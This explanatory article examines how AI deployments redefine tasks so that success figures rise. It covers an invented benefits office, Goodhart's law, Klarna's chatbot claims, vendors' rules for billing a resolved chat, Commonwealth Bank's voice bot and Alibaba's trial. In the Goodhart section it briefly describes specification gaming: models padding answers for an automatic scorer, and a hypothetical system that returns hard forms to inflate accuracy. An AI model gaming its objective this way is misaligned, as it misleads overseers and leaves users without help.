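# AI deployments that redefine the task so that the AI appears to succeed

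## How a deployment can change the task it is judged on

Organisations often change work when they hand it to an AI system. An office that buys software to read applications may redesign the application form first, and a clinic that installs a chatbot may offer it only to patients who can type out their symptoms. *Task redefinition* occurs when an organisation deploying AI changes which cases count, what counts as success, or who does which part of the work. The *original task* is the work as people did and judged it before the deployment.

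Redefining the task matters mainly for comparisons. An AI system's success rate can show that it outperforms the staff it replaced only if both success rates measure the same task. If the task has changed, the reported rate can rise while users end up worse off. It can also rise because the new arrangement is better, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

Redefinition takes five forms, and one deployment can combine several of them.

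- *Narrowed scope*: the AI handles only the easier or tidier cases, or its evaluators count only those. A post office's sorting machine reads printed labels, handwritten parcels go to a side table, and the published error rate covers the printed ones.
- *Shifted work*: users, staff or third parties do work that the service used to do. At a supermarket self-checkout the customer does the scanning.
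- *Dropped quality*: nobody measures or requires something that mattered in the original task. A restaurant has software translate its menu and checks that every dish has an English name, but not whether a diner with a nut allergy could tell which dishes to avoid.
- *Changed counting*: the organisation alters the rule for what counts as a success, or who is in the total. A bus company adopts scheduling software and in the same month stops including cancelled buses in its punctuality figures.
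- *Borrowed credit*: the AI gets the credit for what people had already found out or done. A garage's diagnostic program names a worn bearing after the mechanic has heard the noise and typed "worn bearing?" into the notes.

Changes in how success is counted often involve the *denominator*, the total used to calculate a success rate. A helpline can divide by everyone who called or only by the callers it answered. Similarly, a customer-service department can choose whether to count an abandoned chat as resolved.

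### An invented example: the benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 applications. Its clerks decide all of them, 900 correctly, and each application takes 20 minutes of the office's time and 10 minutes of the applicant's.

The office then installs an AI system that accepts only a strict form, which takes an applicant 25 minutes to fill in. The system accepts 700 forms on the first try and returns 300. Of the people whose forms are returned, 150 spend another 25 minutes on a new one, which the system accepts, and the other 150 give up. The system decides 96% of the accepted forms correctly, and the office spends 2 minutes on each submission.

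| | Clerks | AI with the strict form |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Submissions | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| Decisions | 1,000 | 850 |
| Correct decisions | 900 | 816 |
| Reported accuracy | 90% | 96% |
| Office time | 333 hours | 38 hours |
| Applicants' time | 167 hours | 479 hours |
| Total time | 500 hours | about 517 hours |

The office can truthfully report that accuracy rose from 90% to 96%, but it now measures accuracy over the 850 accepted forms instead of all 1,000 applicants. Correct decisions per 1,000 applicants have fallen from 900 to 816. The office saves 295 hours, but applicants spend about 312 hours more, so the work as a whole takes slightly longer. The office has narrowed the scope of the task, shifted work to applicants and changed what it counts.

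The 96% also doesn't establish that the AI decides better than a clerk. If the 150 people who gave up had the most complicated cases, clerks could have got 816 of the other 850 right (96%) and 84 of those 150 right (56%), which adds up to their old score of 900. In that case, the AI only matches the clerks on the forms it accepts, and the whole rise in accuracy comes from leaving out the hard cases.

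In the office's defence, the AI issued 34 wrong decisions, while the clerks issued 100. If a wrong decision does more damage than no decision, as when an office pays someone by mistake and later demands the money back, some applicants have gained. The office could also let the 150 who gave up apply to a clerk in the old way, which would take 50 office hours. Even if the clerks got only 84 of those cases right, the total would return to 900 correct decisions, using about a quarter of the original office time. Applicants would still spend three times as long as before, and whether that is acceptable depends on what they get in return, perhaps a faster answer.

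### Construct validity

*Construct validity*, an idea from psychological testing, is the degree to which a measure captures what people say it measures. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) takes its definition from a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who held that the issue arises whenever a tester reads a score as a sign of a quality that can't be measured directly. Nothing measures "reasoning" or "good service" the way a ruler measures length, so people have to argue that a score reflects the quality.

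*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark, meaning a standard test for AI models, into a phenomenon of interest, a task that stands in for it and a metric that scores the task. Somebody then makes a claim based on the score. In one well-known benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. At the benefits office, the phenomenon is correct decisions for the people who apply. The office kept the same metric, the share of decisions that are correct, but the task changed from deciding applications to deciding only the forms that had passed a filter. The metric therefore no longer supported the claim that the service had improved.

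Such gaps are common in AI testing even before deployment. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. One of their examples closely resembles narrowed scope. When a mathematics exam forbids calculators, its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on those questions doesn't reliably predict how it will do with larger numbers.

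Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, examined the validity of benchmarks by running 53 models on 56 of them and correlating the resulting rankings. They reasoned that tests of the same trait should agree more than tests of different traits. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, produced a ranking closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias score when they release a commercial model, so a figure that readers take for fairness may largely reflect reasoning ability. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that this inference has limits, since two bias tests can also disagree because one of them is bad or because each defines bias in its own defensible way.

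Changing the definition of success can also change the results, even when the cases stay the same. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of AI agents for businesses, first counted a run as successful if the agent's verdict matched a reference verdict. It then applied a stricter rule that excluded matching verdicts if the agent had made a disqualifying error along the way. Success rates fell by 4.5 to 13.1 percentage points, depending on the system. The scores for how well each of the 16 systems separated reliable cases from risky ones changed by at most 0.032 on a scale with a maximum of 1. A buyer deciding how many cases to leave to an agent unsupervised would therefore need to know which rule was used, even though the choice of rule would hardly affect a comparison of how well the systems separate cases.

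### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

Accuracy was a reasonable measure of the benefits office's service while clerks decided every application, but it stopped being one when applicants began to drop out before they were counted. A benchmark, by contrast, can measure the wrong thing from the day it is published.

Economists know the general pattern as *Goodhart's law*. Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The popular wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the law and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. Strathern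 was writing about audits of British universities. According to the abstract of her essay *'Improving ratings'* (put online by Cambridge University Press in 2009), the auditors examined students' education less than the institution's provision for it. A university could therefore do well on provision regardless of what its students learned.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a measure *M* can diverge from a goal *G*. In the simplest, *M* equals *G* plus random noise, so cases picked for the highest *M* also tend to have high noise, and we should expect their *G* to be lower than *M* suggests. In the extremal kind, selection pushes *M* into a range where its old relation to *G* no longer holds. In the adversarial kind, somebody with other aims exploits the measure. The causal kind, in which the person who relies on the measure takes an action that breaks its link to the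 goal, fits redefinition best. In their example, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, but builds so many that they alter the wind. An office that introduces a strict form and then tracks its accuracy has likewise changed which people the accuracy figure covers.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, where pushing a measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong law, where it damages the goal. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how likely very large gaps between the measure and the goal are (the tail of the discrepancy). The benefits office looks like the strong case, since its accuracy rose six points while it made 84 fewer correct decisions. However, the proof concerns a measure that is optimized ever harder, and the office changed its form only once.

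The best-known related problem in AI research is *specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, in which a system optimises the objective it was given in a way that "subverts the designer/programmer's intent", as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) puts it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a simple example. If better answers tend to be longer because they contain more information, a model trained against an automatic scorer may learn to write longer answers without making them more informative. The paper distinguishes this from cases where a model actively manipulates its scorer, which its authors thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do.

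When a deployer redefines the task, people make the change rather than the AI. The AI in the benefits office reads forms and decides them, mostly correctly, as its makers intended. People chose the strict form and chose to count only the forms that got through. They may not have meant to mislead anyone, although a manager whose budget depends on the figure has a reason not to look too closely. An engineer who suspects specification gaming can inspect the model's outputs and training objective, and retrain it if necessary. At the benefits office that inspection would find nothing wrong, because the evidence is in applications that the model never decided. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) makes the more general point that neither a model's weights nor its final answers show who notices and corrects errors.

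The two failures can also occur together. If the office trained its system to maximise measured accuracy, the system might learn to return every form that looked hard. It would then be gaming its objective, but only because the office had decided not to count returned forms.

### Earlier accounts of adapting to machines

Several writers described parts of this problem before the current generation of AI. In *Agents of Alienation*, an essay from the days of Apple's Newton handheld computer, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier told users of software "agents", "You change yourself in order to make the agent look smart." He thought Newton owners contorted themselves to take simple notes and favoured tasks that fit a database. Lanier applied the same reasoning to the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell it from a person. The human is the most flexible part of that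 experiment, so a machine might pass because the human has changed rather than the computer. This argument about measurement holds even if one rejects his larger claim that agents are "both wrong and evil".

Users of current agents report something similar. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examined posts by people who ran an agent called OpenClaw. After failures, some of them kept using the agent but asked less of it, and they went back to checking its work because they couldn't tell a finished run from an empty one. The posts can't establish how common this is, but they make continued use a doubtful measure of success, since these users would all count as retained.

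In his talk *The Great AI Fallacy*, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence describes the fallacy as the implicit promise that AI will be the first wave of automation to adapt to people, where earlier waves made people adapt to machines. Lawrence sees no evidence for this, and his description of the engineering suggests why. To automate a complex decision, engineers look for repetitive parts with well-defined inputs and outputs, which can mean reshaping the problem and filtering out exceptions beforehand. On this account, narrowing the task is an ordinary design step. Language models weaken the argument somewhat, since they accept free text and an applicant could in principle just write a letter. But they also create work for users. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists the difficulty of writing prompts and the effort of verifying outputs among the burdens that older surveys of software users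 miss.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi focuses on a machine's surroundings rather than its user. In robotics, an envelope is the space within which a robot can work successfully. In *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, Floridi (2019) uses *enveloping* to mean rebuilding an environment around what a machine can do. A dishwasher, for example, is a waterproof box built around a simple mechanism, rather than an android that washes dishes at the sink. Amazon also designs warehouses around its robots. A driverless shuttle is plausible at an airport, where the operator controls the roads, but much less so as the school bus in Floridi's village, which has to cope with snow and no satellite signal. He considers enveloping the sensible route to useful AI because it turns tasks that demand skill into tasks that demand only computation. But in *Enveloping the World*, Floridi (2013)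 had also raised the worry that people might have to adapt, asking whether technologies would empower them or "force us to adjust to them".

Somebody has to do the work of adjusting, and research on public services has studied who does it. *Administrative burden* is the difficulty citizens face in dealing with the state. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, divide it into learning costs (finding out what exists and whether one qualifies), compliance costs (forms and documents) and psychological costs such as stigma and stress. Herd and Moynihan (2018), in a later book also titled *Administrative Burden*, emphasise that a government can shift these costs between citizens and itself. For example, it can require applicants to provide a document that proves citizenship, or have its own staff check a database.

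Herd and Moynihan's evidence makes the invented benefits office more believable. In one experiment they cite, helping families complete the application form for US student aid raised college enrolment by 29%. A form can therefore determine who receives a service, regardless of who is entitled to it. They also find that the least advantaged people tend to face the heaviest burdens and have the fewest resources to overcome them, so the applicants who drop out of a denominator are unlikely to be a random sample.

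### When redefinition is legitimate, and what makes it quiet

A dishwasher changes what washing up involves, but someone still has to scrape the plates, load the racks and wash the wooden boards by hand. Few owners feel cheated, because they can see whether the plates are clean, the household that loads the machine also gets the free time, and anything that doesn't fit can be washed in the sink. Cash machines gave customers some of the tellers' work and didn't provide the other help a teller could give. In return, customers could get money at midnight, and those who preferred a teller could still queue for one, at least while the branch stayed open.

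Extra work for the user can be justified in public services too. Moynihan and colleagues say that burdens often serve legitimate purposes. An eligibility check, for example, takes up applicants' time but protects money meant for people who qualify. The case for a redefinition depends on whether the original purpose is still met, for whom it is met, and whether the people who do the extra work share in the gain.

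A redefinition is quiet when people who rely on the reported figure cannot see that the task has changed. The measure usually keeps its name, as when the benefits office reported "accuracy" both before and after the change. The new burdens tend to go unrecorded, since an office logs its clerks' time but not its applicants'. Moynihan and colleagues add that officials can present a change in burden as a technical fix because the details of administration are largely invisible to the public and even to most policymakers. They call this "hidden politics" and trace it through the Medicaid health programme in Wisconsin, where the level of burden shifted with the political philosophy of three successive governors.

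The task can also change quietly without anyone planning it. Engineers split a large system into parts and give each part to a separate team, and Lawrence remarks that no one is then concerned about the system as a whole. In the benefits office, one team might be responsible for the form, another for the model and another for the monthly statistics. Each team could do its job well, but none would report the 150 people who gave up.

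## Klarna's customer-service assistant and what counts as a resolved chat

Some customers close a customer-service chat without getting what they needed, like the applicants who gave up at the benefits office. In a company's logs, they look much like satisfied customers, who also close the window. This makes it hard to interpret the results of Klarna's customer-service assistant, one of the best-known AI deployments in business. Klarna is a Swedish lender that lets online shoppers buy now and pay later.

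### The claims of February 2024

Klarna launched a chat assistant built on OpenAI's models in early 2024 and published results after one month. According to its press release, carried in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The release also said that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents and resolved their "errands" in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before. Repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, which Klarna attributed to more accurate answers. The announcement caused shares in the call-centre company Teleperformance to fall sharply, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025).

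The assistant clearly improved part of the service by answering at any hour and in more than 35 languages. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, argued in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that many immigrants and expatriates got much better service as a result.

The comparison with human agents is harder to assess. In its list of results, Klarna didn't define a repeat enquiry or say how many days it had waited for one, and with a month of data it can't have waited long. It also didn't say whether the 2.3 million chats included those the assistant had passed to a person. That could matter a good deal, because when the technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the assistant in 2024, it quoted the help pages and soon handed him over, "basically as a filter to get to customer support". He praised it, though, for not making things up. *As Klarna flips from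 AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports his test.

Klarna bought its customer service from outside suppliers, and Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the assistant had reduced the number of agents the company needed from an average of 3,000 to a little over 2,000. The assistant took two thirds of the chats but replaced less than a quarter of the agents, since 700 is 23% of 3,000. If all 3,000 had worked only on chats, each chat left to people would have needed six to seven times as much staff time as each one the assistant took. The true ratio is probably lower, because some agents presumably answered phones or emails. Still, the assistant seems to have got the short, simple chats, so this appears to be a case of narrowed scope.

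If so, the fall from 11 minutes to 2 comes partly from comparing easy chats with all chats. The satisfaction scores may also compare different groups. Siemiatkowski described "people who choose to interact with the AI chatbot" as very happy, but people who choose a chatbot may differ from those who ask for a person. Agents who get the harder cases also meet more annoyed customers, so equal scores don't show that the assistant would do as well as an agent on the same question. Testing that requires comparing similar customers, as Alibaba did in a randomised trial of an AI agent.

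Klarna's $40 million savings figure was a forecast. Siemiatkowski explained it as the difference between what the company had budgeted for outside agents that year and what it now expected to spend. The newsletter Fintech Takes later compared the figure with the accounts in Klarna's F-1, the filing that a foreign company makes before it sells shares in the United States. Spending on customer service and operations fell about 16%, from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, before the assistant existed. It fell about 15%, to $203 million, in 2024, the year the assistant launched.

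The assistant may still have saved money, but the totals in those accounts don't isolate its contribution. Klarna's business was growing, and the easy savings of 2023 might have run out. Siemiatkowski also told CBS News that agents already had an AI "co-pilot" before the chat assistant went live, so some of the earlier decline may also be due to AI.

### "Lower quality", and what Klarna did about it

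In February 2025 Siemiatkowski was still saying that AI could already do every job that people do. In May he told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how Klarna had organised the work, and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting so that customers could always reach a person. Ivanova reports that it started with a pilot of two freelance agents in what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type of setup", in which people choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden.

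Klarna denied that it was giving up on AI. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "very much still AI-first" and was still not replacing employees who left. March (2025) describes in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* how Siemiatkowski clarified his remarks later that month. In June he said AI would take away "boring jobs" while Klarna promised its customers a human connection, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers 'Human Connection' Amid AI Adoption*.

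Siemiatkowski didn't say in the May interview which part of the service had got worse, so his remarks don't establish that the chatbot had failed. The Star notes that Klarna had also outsourced more of its operations during its leaner years. He proposed investing in the quality of *human* support, so he may have been talking about cheap call centres as much as about software.

Siemiatkowski gave no measure of quality. In its report on the first quarter of 2025, published the same month, Klarna said that customer satisfaction had held steady after it introduced the assistant. It also reported that customer service cost $0.19 per transaction, down from $0.32 two years earlier, as the trade publication CX Dive noted. Siemiatkowski and the report could both be right if the satisfaction survey missed the drop in quality he had in mind. For example, a customer might be content with a quick answer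 to a simple question but find months later that no one can sort out a complicated one. Klarna hasn't published anything that would settle whether quality fell in this way.

Some of the original figures were later described differently. In May 2025 a spokesperson told CX Dive that the assistant handled two thirds of all customer inquiries and had improved response times by 82%. In the 2024 release, the two thirds was a share of chats, which excludes phone calls and emails. The fall from 11 minutes to 2 is also 82%, but Klarna had presented it as the time customers took to resolve an errand, which differs from response time because a company can reply in seconds and still take a week to solve the problem. CX Dive may have paraphrased loosely, but someone who read only the later version would get a different idea of what Klarna had measured.

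By September 2025, on the eve of its stock-market listing, Klarna had more than two dozen open positions. Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) reports Siemiatkowski saying that the company had "over indexed" on using AI to cut costs and had spent six months trying to "course correct". In November he raised the claims for the assistant, saying it did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. CX Dive compared this with the quarter's accounts, which showed customer service and operations costs of $50 million, up from $42 million a year earlier. Those costs rose 19% while Klarna's active users grew 32%, so the cost per user fell by roughly a tenth. The saving may therefore well be real, even though total costs rose.

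Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained that the assistant gave generic answers and couldn't deal with complicated questions. She called Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment", but she also thought that many of the questions it gets are repetitive, fairly simple and "a perfect candidate for AI", with the nuanced ones going to people. Klarna more or less agrees with that division of labour, which is reasonable provided that customers with nuanced questions reach someone who can answer them.

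The November 2025 figures appear to be the latest that Klarna has given on customer service. In February 2026 Klarna reported that its headcount had fallen by 49% since the end of 2022 while revenue had slightly more than doubled. The drop in headcount is little evidence of the chat assistant's effect, because the agents it replaced worked for suppliers and were never part of Klarna's headcount. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced another assistant in November 2026, which works through WhatsApp and iMessage and helps people shop, make bookings and return goods. So far only a small group of early users has it, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026). As of late 2026, Klarna is expanding its use of AI, and its stated policy is that customers who want to talk to a person can do so.

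### Containment, deflection, resolution and repeat contact

Much of the uncertainty about Klarna's results comes from terms that the industry uses loosely.

- The *containment rate* is the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a human agent.
- *Deflection* means keeping a request away from staff who would otherwise have had to handle it, for instance by showing the customer a help article.
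- A *resolution*, in the ordinary sense, is a solved problem: the refund has arrived, or the customer now knows why it won't.
- A *repeat contact* is a further contact by the same customer about the same problem within a set number of days.

A company can calculate containment from its own logs within minutes. Measuring deflection takes some guesswork, because no one knows how many people who read a help article would otherwise have written in. To count repeat contacts, the company has to recognise the same person and the same problem, perhaps across chat, email and phone. To measure resolution, it has to find out what happened to the customer afterwards. Companies are therefore tempted to report containment as resolution.

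Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, complains on its blog that most vendors optimise for the number of engagements or deflections, and insists that a conversation that "simply ends" is not a resolution. Zendesk is criticising its competitors, but its distinction between ended and resolved conversations is sound.

### Whether a customer who leaves counts as resolved

Klarna hasn't explained how it decides that a chat is resolved. Several software vendors have explained how they decide, because they charge per resolution and their customers want to know what they are paying for. Their rules give a good idea of ordinary practice, though Klarna's may differ.

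Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that its AI agent, Fin, resolves. A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer writes something like "That helped" after Fin's last answer. It is "assumed" if the customer leaves without asking for more help. According to Intercom's help page, if a customer is frustrated with the answer and just leaves, Intercom counts an assumed resolution and charges for it.

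The rule has some protections. Intercom charges nothing if Fin only greeted the customer, or if it asked a clarifying question and got no reply. Fin is supposed to hand the conversation to a person, free of charge, when it detects frustration. If the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the resolution, even in a later billing period. Intercom lists no deduction for a customer who starts a new conversation or phones instead.

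Other counting rules also disadvantage the buyer. Some companies have Fin collect information before it passes a customer to a person. If a customer asks for a person but stops replying without giving that information, Intercom still counts the chat as resolved. A reply from a human colleague doesn't necessarily change the count either, because the count depends on whether the customer asked for further help. In a thread on Intercom's forum, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a user asked why he would write to a customer in the same chat if not to solve the customer's problem. An Intercom employee replied that Intercom had wrongly told an audience that such a reply would stop the charge.

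Vendors differ mainly in how long they wait before counting a chat as resolved and what they check. SparrowDesk bills a chat as resolved if the customer leaves without replying and stays silent for 24 hours. According to the billing company Metronome, HubSpot waits 72 hours and requires that the chat had no handoff, transfer request or negative feedback.

Under the pricing it introduced in August 2024, Zendesk counted a chat as resolved after 72 hours of inactivity if an AI check found the bot's response relevant. In its older chat widget, a click on a suggested article could count as a resolution. Since 18 May 2026, Zendesk has had a language model read the conversation after 72 hours of silence and judge whether the bot satisfactorily resolved the request. Zendesk records a chat that passes as a "verified resolution" and one that fails as a "contained resolution", which doesn't count against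 the number of resolutions the buyer has paid for.

The new rule is an improvement because it separates customers who stopped replying from those whose problems look solved, and it no longer rewards the vendor for the first group. But the language model is given only the text of the chat, so if the bot writes that a refund is on its way and the refund never arrives, the chat will still look resolved.

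Vendors have some reason to count a chat as resolved when the customer leaves without saying so. Many satisfied customers never confirm that they were helped, and a vendor that counted only confirmed resolutions would miss them. A price also has to be based on something both sides can observe. But it is misleading for a buyer to report the number on the invoice as the share of customers the AI has helped.

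### An invented log of 1,000 chats

Suppose a company's bot receives 1,000 chats from 1,000 customers in a week. It passes 300 to human agents and keeps the other 700. Of those 700, 400 customers get their problem solved, 120 give up for good, and 180 come back within a week about the same problem.

| What the company counts | Chats | Share of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Containment: the chat never reached a person | 700 | 70% |
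| Contained, with no repeat contact within a week | 520 | 52% |
| Problem solved by the bot | 400 | 40% |

All three percentages are correct and describe the same week. The middle measure is better than containment because it excludes the 180 people who had to return, but it still counts the 120 who gave up as successes. If the window were shortened from a week to 24 hours, it would also count everyone who came back on the second day or later as a success.

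If the bot gave all 700 customers an actual answer, the vendor would charge for 520 to 700 resolutions under a rule like Intercom's, depending on how many of the 180 return to the same conversation rather than opening a new one. At $0.99 each, the company would pay $515 to $693, or $1.29 to $1.73 per problem the bot solved.

Repeat contacts can even raise the containment rate. Suppose all 180 returning customers try the bot again and it solves their problems. The log now contains 1,180 chats, of which 880 stayed with the bot, so containment has risen from 70% to 75%. If the bot had solved those problems the first time, containment would have stayed at 70% and 180 people would not have needed a second chat.

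A fall in repeat contacts, such as the 25% that Klarna reported, is ambiguous for a similar reason. In the invented log, a 25% fall means that 45 fewer people come back. This raises the "no repeat contact" figure from 52% to 56.5%, whether the bot solved their problems or they gave up. The share of problems the bot solves rises from 40% to 44.5% in the first case but stays at 40% in the second. Klarna's explanation, that its assistant gave more accurate answers, could well be right, but confirming it would require asking a sample of the customers who didn't return.

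The invented bot may still be worth buying. It solves 400 problems, presumably sooner than if those customers had queued for an agent. Even if all 180 returning customers end up with a person, the agents deal with 480 people instead of 1,000 and can spend twice as long on each. Whether these benefits outweigh the harm to the 120 who gave up depends on what they wanted. The loss is small if a shopper never learns when a sale ends, but a borrower who gives up on disputing a late fee loses money.

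### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's biggest bank, relied on a similar figure in a decision about jobs. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, 45 of them because of a new AI voice bot on its customer enquiry line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bot triages incoming calls (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). The bank claimed that it had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but staff reported rising workloads, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*.

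Members of the Finance Sector Union said that call volumes were in fact rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union said in *WIN*, its announcement of the outcome, that it took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank wouldn't be open about its call volumes.

In August the bank withdrew the 45 job cuts. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", that the roles were not redundant and that it had apologised to the staff. They could stay, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment. The union says management admitted it hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) cites an Australian Financial Review report that the bank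 had also conceded that workloads had increased.

The bank and the union may both have been right about the calls. A bot can take 2,000 calls a week off the agents while the total grows by more than that for unrelated reasons. Some of the extra calls may also have come from people whom the bot had failed to help the first time, but nothing the bank or the union has said establishes this. By its own account, the bank's mistake was the staffing decision. A bank can use the number of calls a bot takes to work out how many agents it can spare only if the number of incoming calls stays the same.

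## Alibaba's randomised trial of an AI agent in customer service

Klarna compared the chats its assistant took with the chats human workers took, although the two groups of customers probably had different problems. The Chinese company Alibaba avoided this difficulty when it tested an AI agent on Taobao, its main online marketplace, in August 2024. The agent got only standard problems, but Alibaba also recorded how human workers handled problems of the same kind. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) reports the results, which cover 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats.

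### How the trial worked

Taobao's customer-service workers are freelancers who work remotely and usually have about three chats open at once. A simple rule-based chatbot handles each chat first and passes the ones it can't resolve to these workers. For the trial, Alibaba's system labelled those chats "AI-eligible" if they concerned standard problems that the agent was supposed to be able to solve by itself, and "AI-ineligible" otherwise. Only 5.8% of chats were AI-eligible.

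Alibaba randomly assigned the workers to two groups. The 345 control workers handled every chat themselves. From 15 to 31 August, the 302 treated workers supervised the agent on AI-eligible chats and handled the rest themselves. The control workers' chats were also labelled as AI-eligible or not, so Wang and colleagues could compare AI-eligible chats between the two groups. They also measured how much each group's results changed from the first half of August, before the agent started, to the second.

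The agent used a large language model to work out the problem from the customer's orders and earlier chats, ask follow-up questions and propose a solution. It followed the same standard procedures as the human workers. A worker could take over from it in three situations:

- *Technical handover*: monitoring software noticed that the customer had moved on to a problem the agent couldn't deal with.
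- *Emotional handover*: the software detected frustration, or doubts about who or what was answering.
- *Worker's own decision*: the worker saw trouble coming and stepped in without an alert.

After any handover, the worker finished the chat. Wang and colleagues measured speed by the length of the chat, which averaged just under eight minutes. They measured quality by the customer's rating from 1 to 5 and by repeat contact within seven days.

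### Opposite effects in one average

| Effect of deploying the agent | All chats | AI-eligible (5.8%) | AI-ineligible (94.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | −3.1% | −15.5% | −1.8% |
| Repeat contact within seven days | +0.3 points* | +2.3 points* | +0.2 points* |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.055* | −0.412 | +0.091 |

*Not statistically significant. Lengths are exact conversions of the paper's logarithmic estimates.

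Ratings fell by 0.41 points on AI-eligible chats, a large drop given an average rating of 3.57, and rose slightly on the chats that human agents kept. Over all chats, the deployment still looks like a modest success, because chats got slightly shorter and neither measure of quality changed by more than chance could explain.

The loss barely affects the overall figure because so few chats were AI-eligible. Weighting the two rating effects by their shares of chats gives a gain of about 0.06 points, close to the 0.055 that Wang and colleagues estimated for all chats. If both effects stayed the same size while Alibaba gave the agent more chats, the overall gain would disappear once the agent's share reached about 18%, and a larger share would lower the average rating. The effects would probably change, though, because workers with fewer chats might do even better on the rest, while the agent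 would meet harder problems. Still, a manager who saw only the overall figure would have no reason to expect that expanding the system might lower ratings.

The trial found no significant change in repeat contact, but for AI-eligible chats the data are compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of about five percentage points. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. The agent may therefore have left slightly more problems unsolved than people did, though the evidence is borderline.

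The higher ratings on AI-ineligible chats are a *spillover*, an effect on work the AI didn't do. Treated workers switched away from these chats less often and spent about 6 seconds less away from each one, compared with an average of 213 seconds. They had as many chats open as before, but the agent wrote the replies in some of them, so the workers could give the others more attention.

This explanation is plausible, but the gain is surprisingly large for such a small reduction in workload. The paper's totals imply that roughly three of a treated worker's forty or so daily chats were AI-eligible, and that the agent finished only one of those three alone. The hourly analysis also gives a smaller rating gain, 0.058 points. Pay may have contributed, because workers earned a quality bonus on AI-ineligible chats, while their pay for AI-eligible ones depended on volume. This gave them a financial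 reason to give any spare attention to the AI-ineligible chats.

### What happened when a person took over

Even on the chats that Alibaba had selected for it, the agent finished only about 35% without help. About 73% of those were about payments and only 3% were about after-sales problems, which made up nearly half of all chats in the trial.

Wang and colleagues assessed each kind of handover by pairing 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that control workers handled from start to finish. They matched the chats on factors including the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's past performance.

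| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 points* | −0.86 |
| Technical handover | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 points* | −0.01* |
| Emotional handover | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker's own decision | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points† | −0.52 |

*Not statistically significant. †Significant only at the 10% level.

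Technical handovers made chats longer, but quality did not fall. They tended to come early in the chat, when the customer was not yet very annoyed and the worker could still sort out the problem in the usual way. Emotional handovers tended to come late, after several fruitless exchanges with the AI agent.

Workers also seem to have tried less hard after emotional handovers. They sent about one fewer message than after technical handovers, asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions. They took the initiative in 44% of chats after emotional handovers, compared with 58% after technical ones, although they showed about as much empathy. A language model scored the messages, and human annotators who checked a sample mostly agreed with its scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is learned helplessness, in which people stop making an effort because they believe it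 won't change anything. Lauren Lu, a co-author of the paper, gives the same explanation in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*.

The figures for emotional handovers probably overstate the harm. A chat enters this group only if it has already gone badly, but it is paired with control chats that only started in the same way, many of which will have gone well. Ratings would therefore look lower even if the agent upset no more customers than a person would. Random assignment doesn't remove the problem, because the kind of handover isn't known until the chat is under way.

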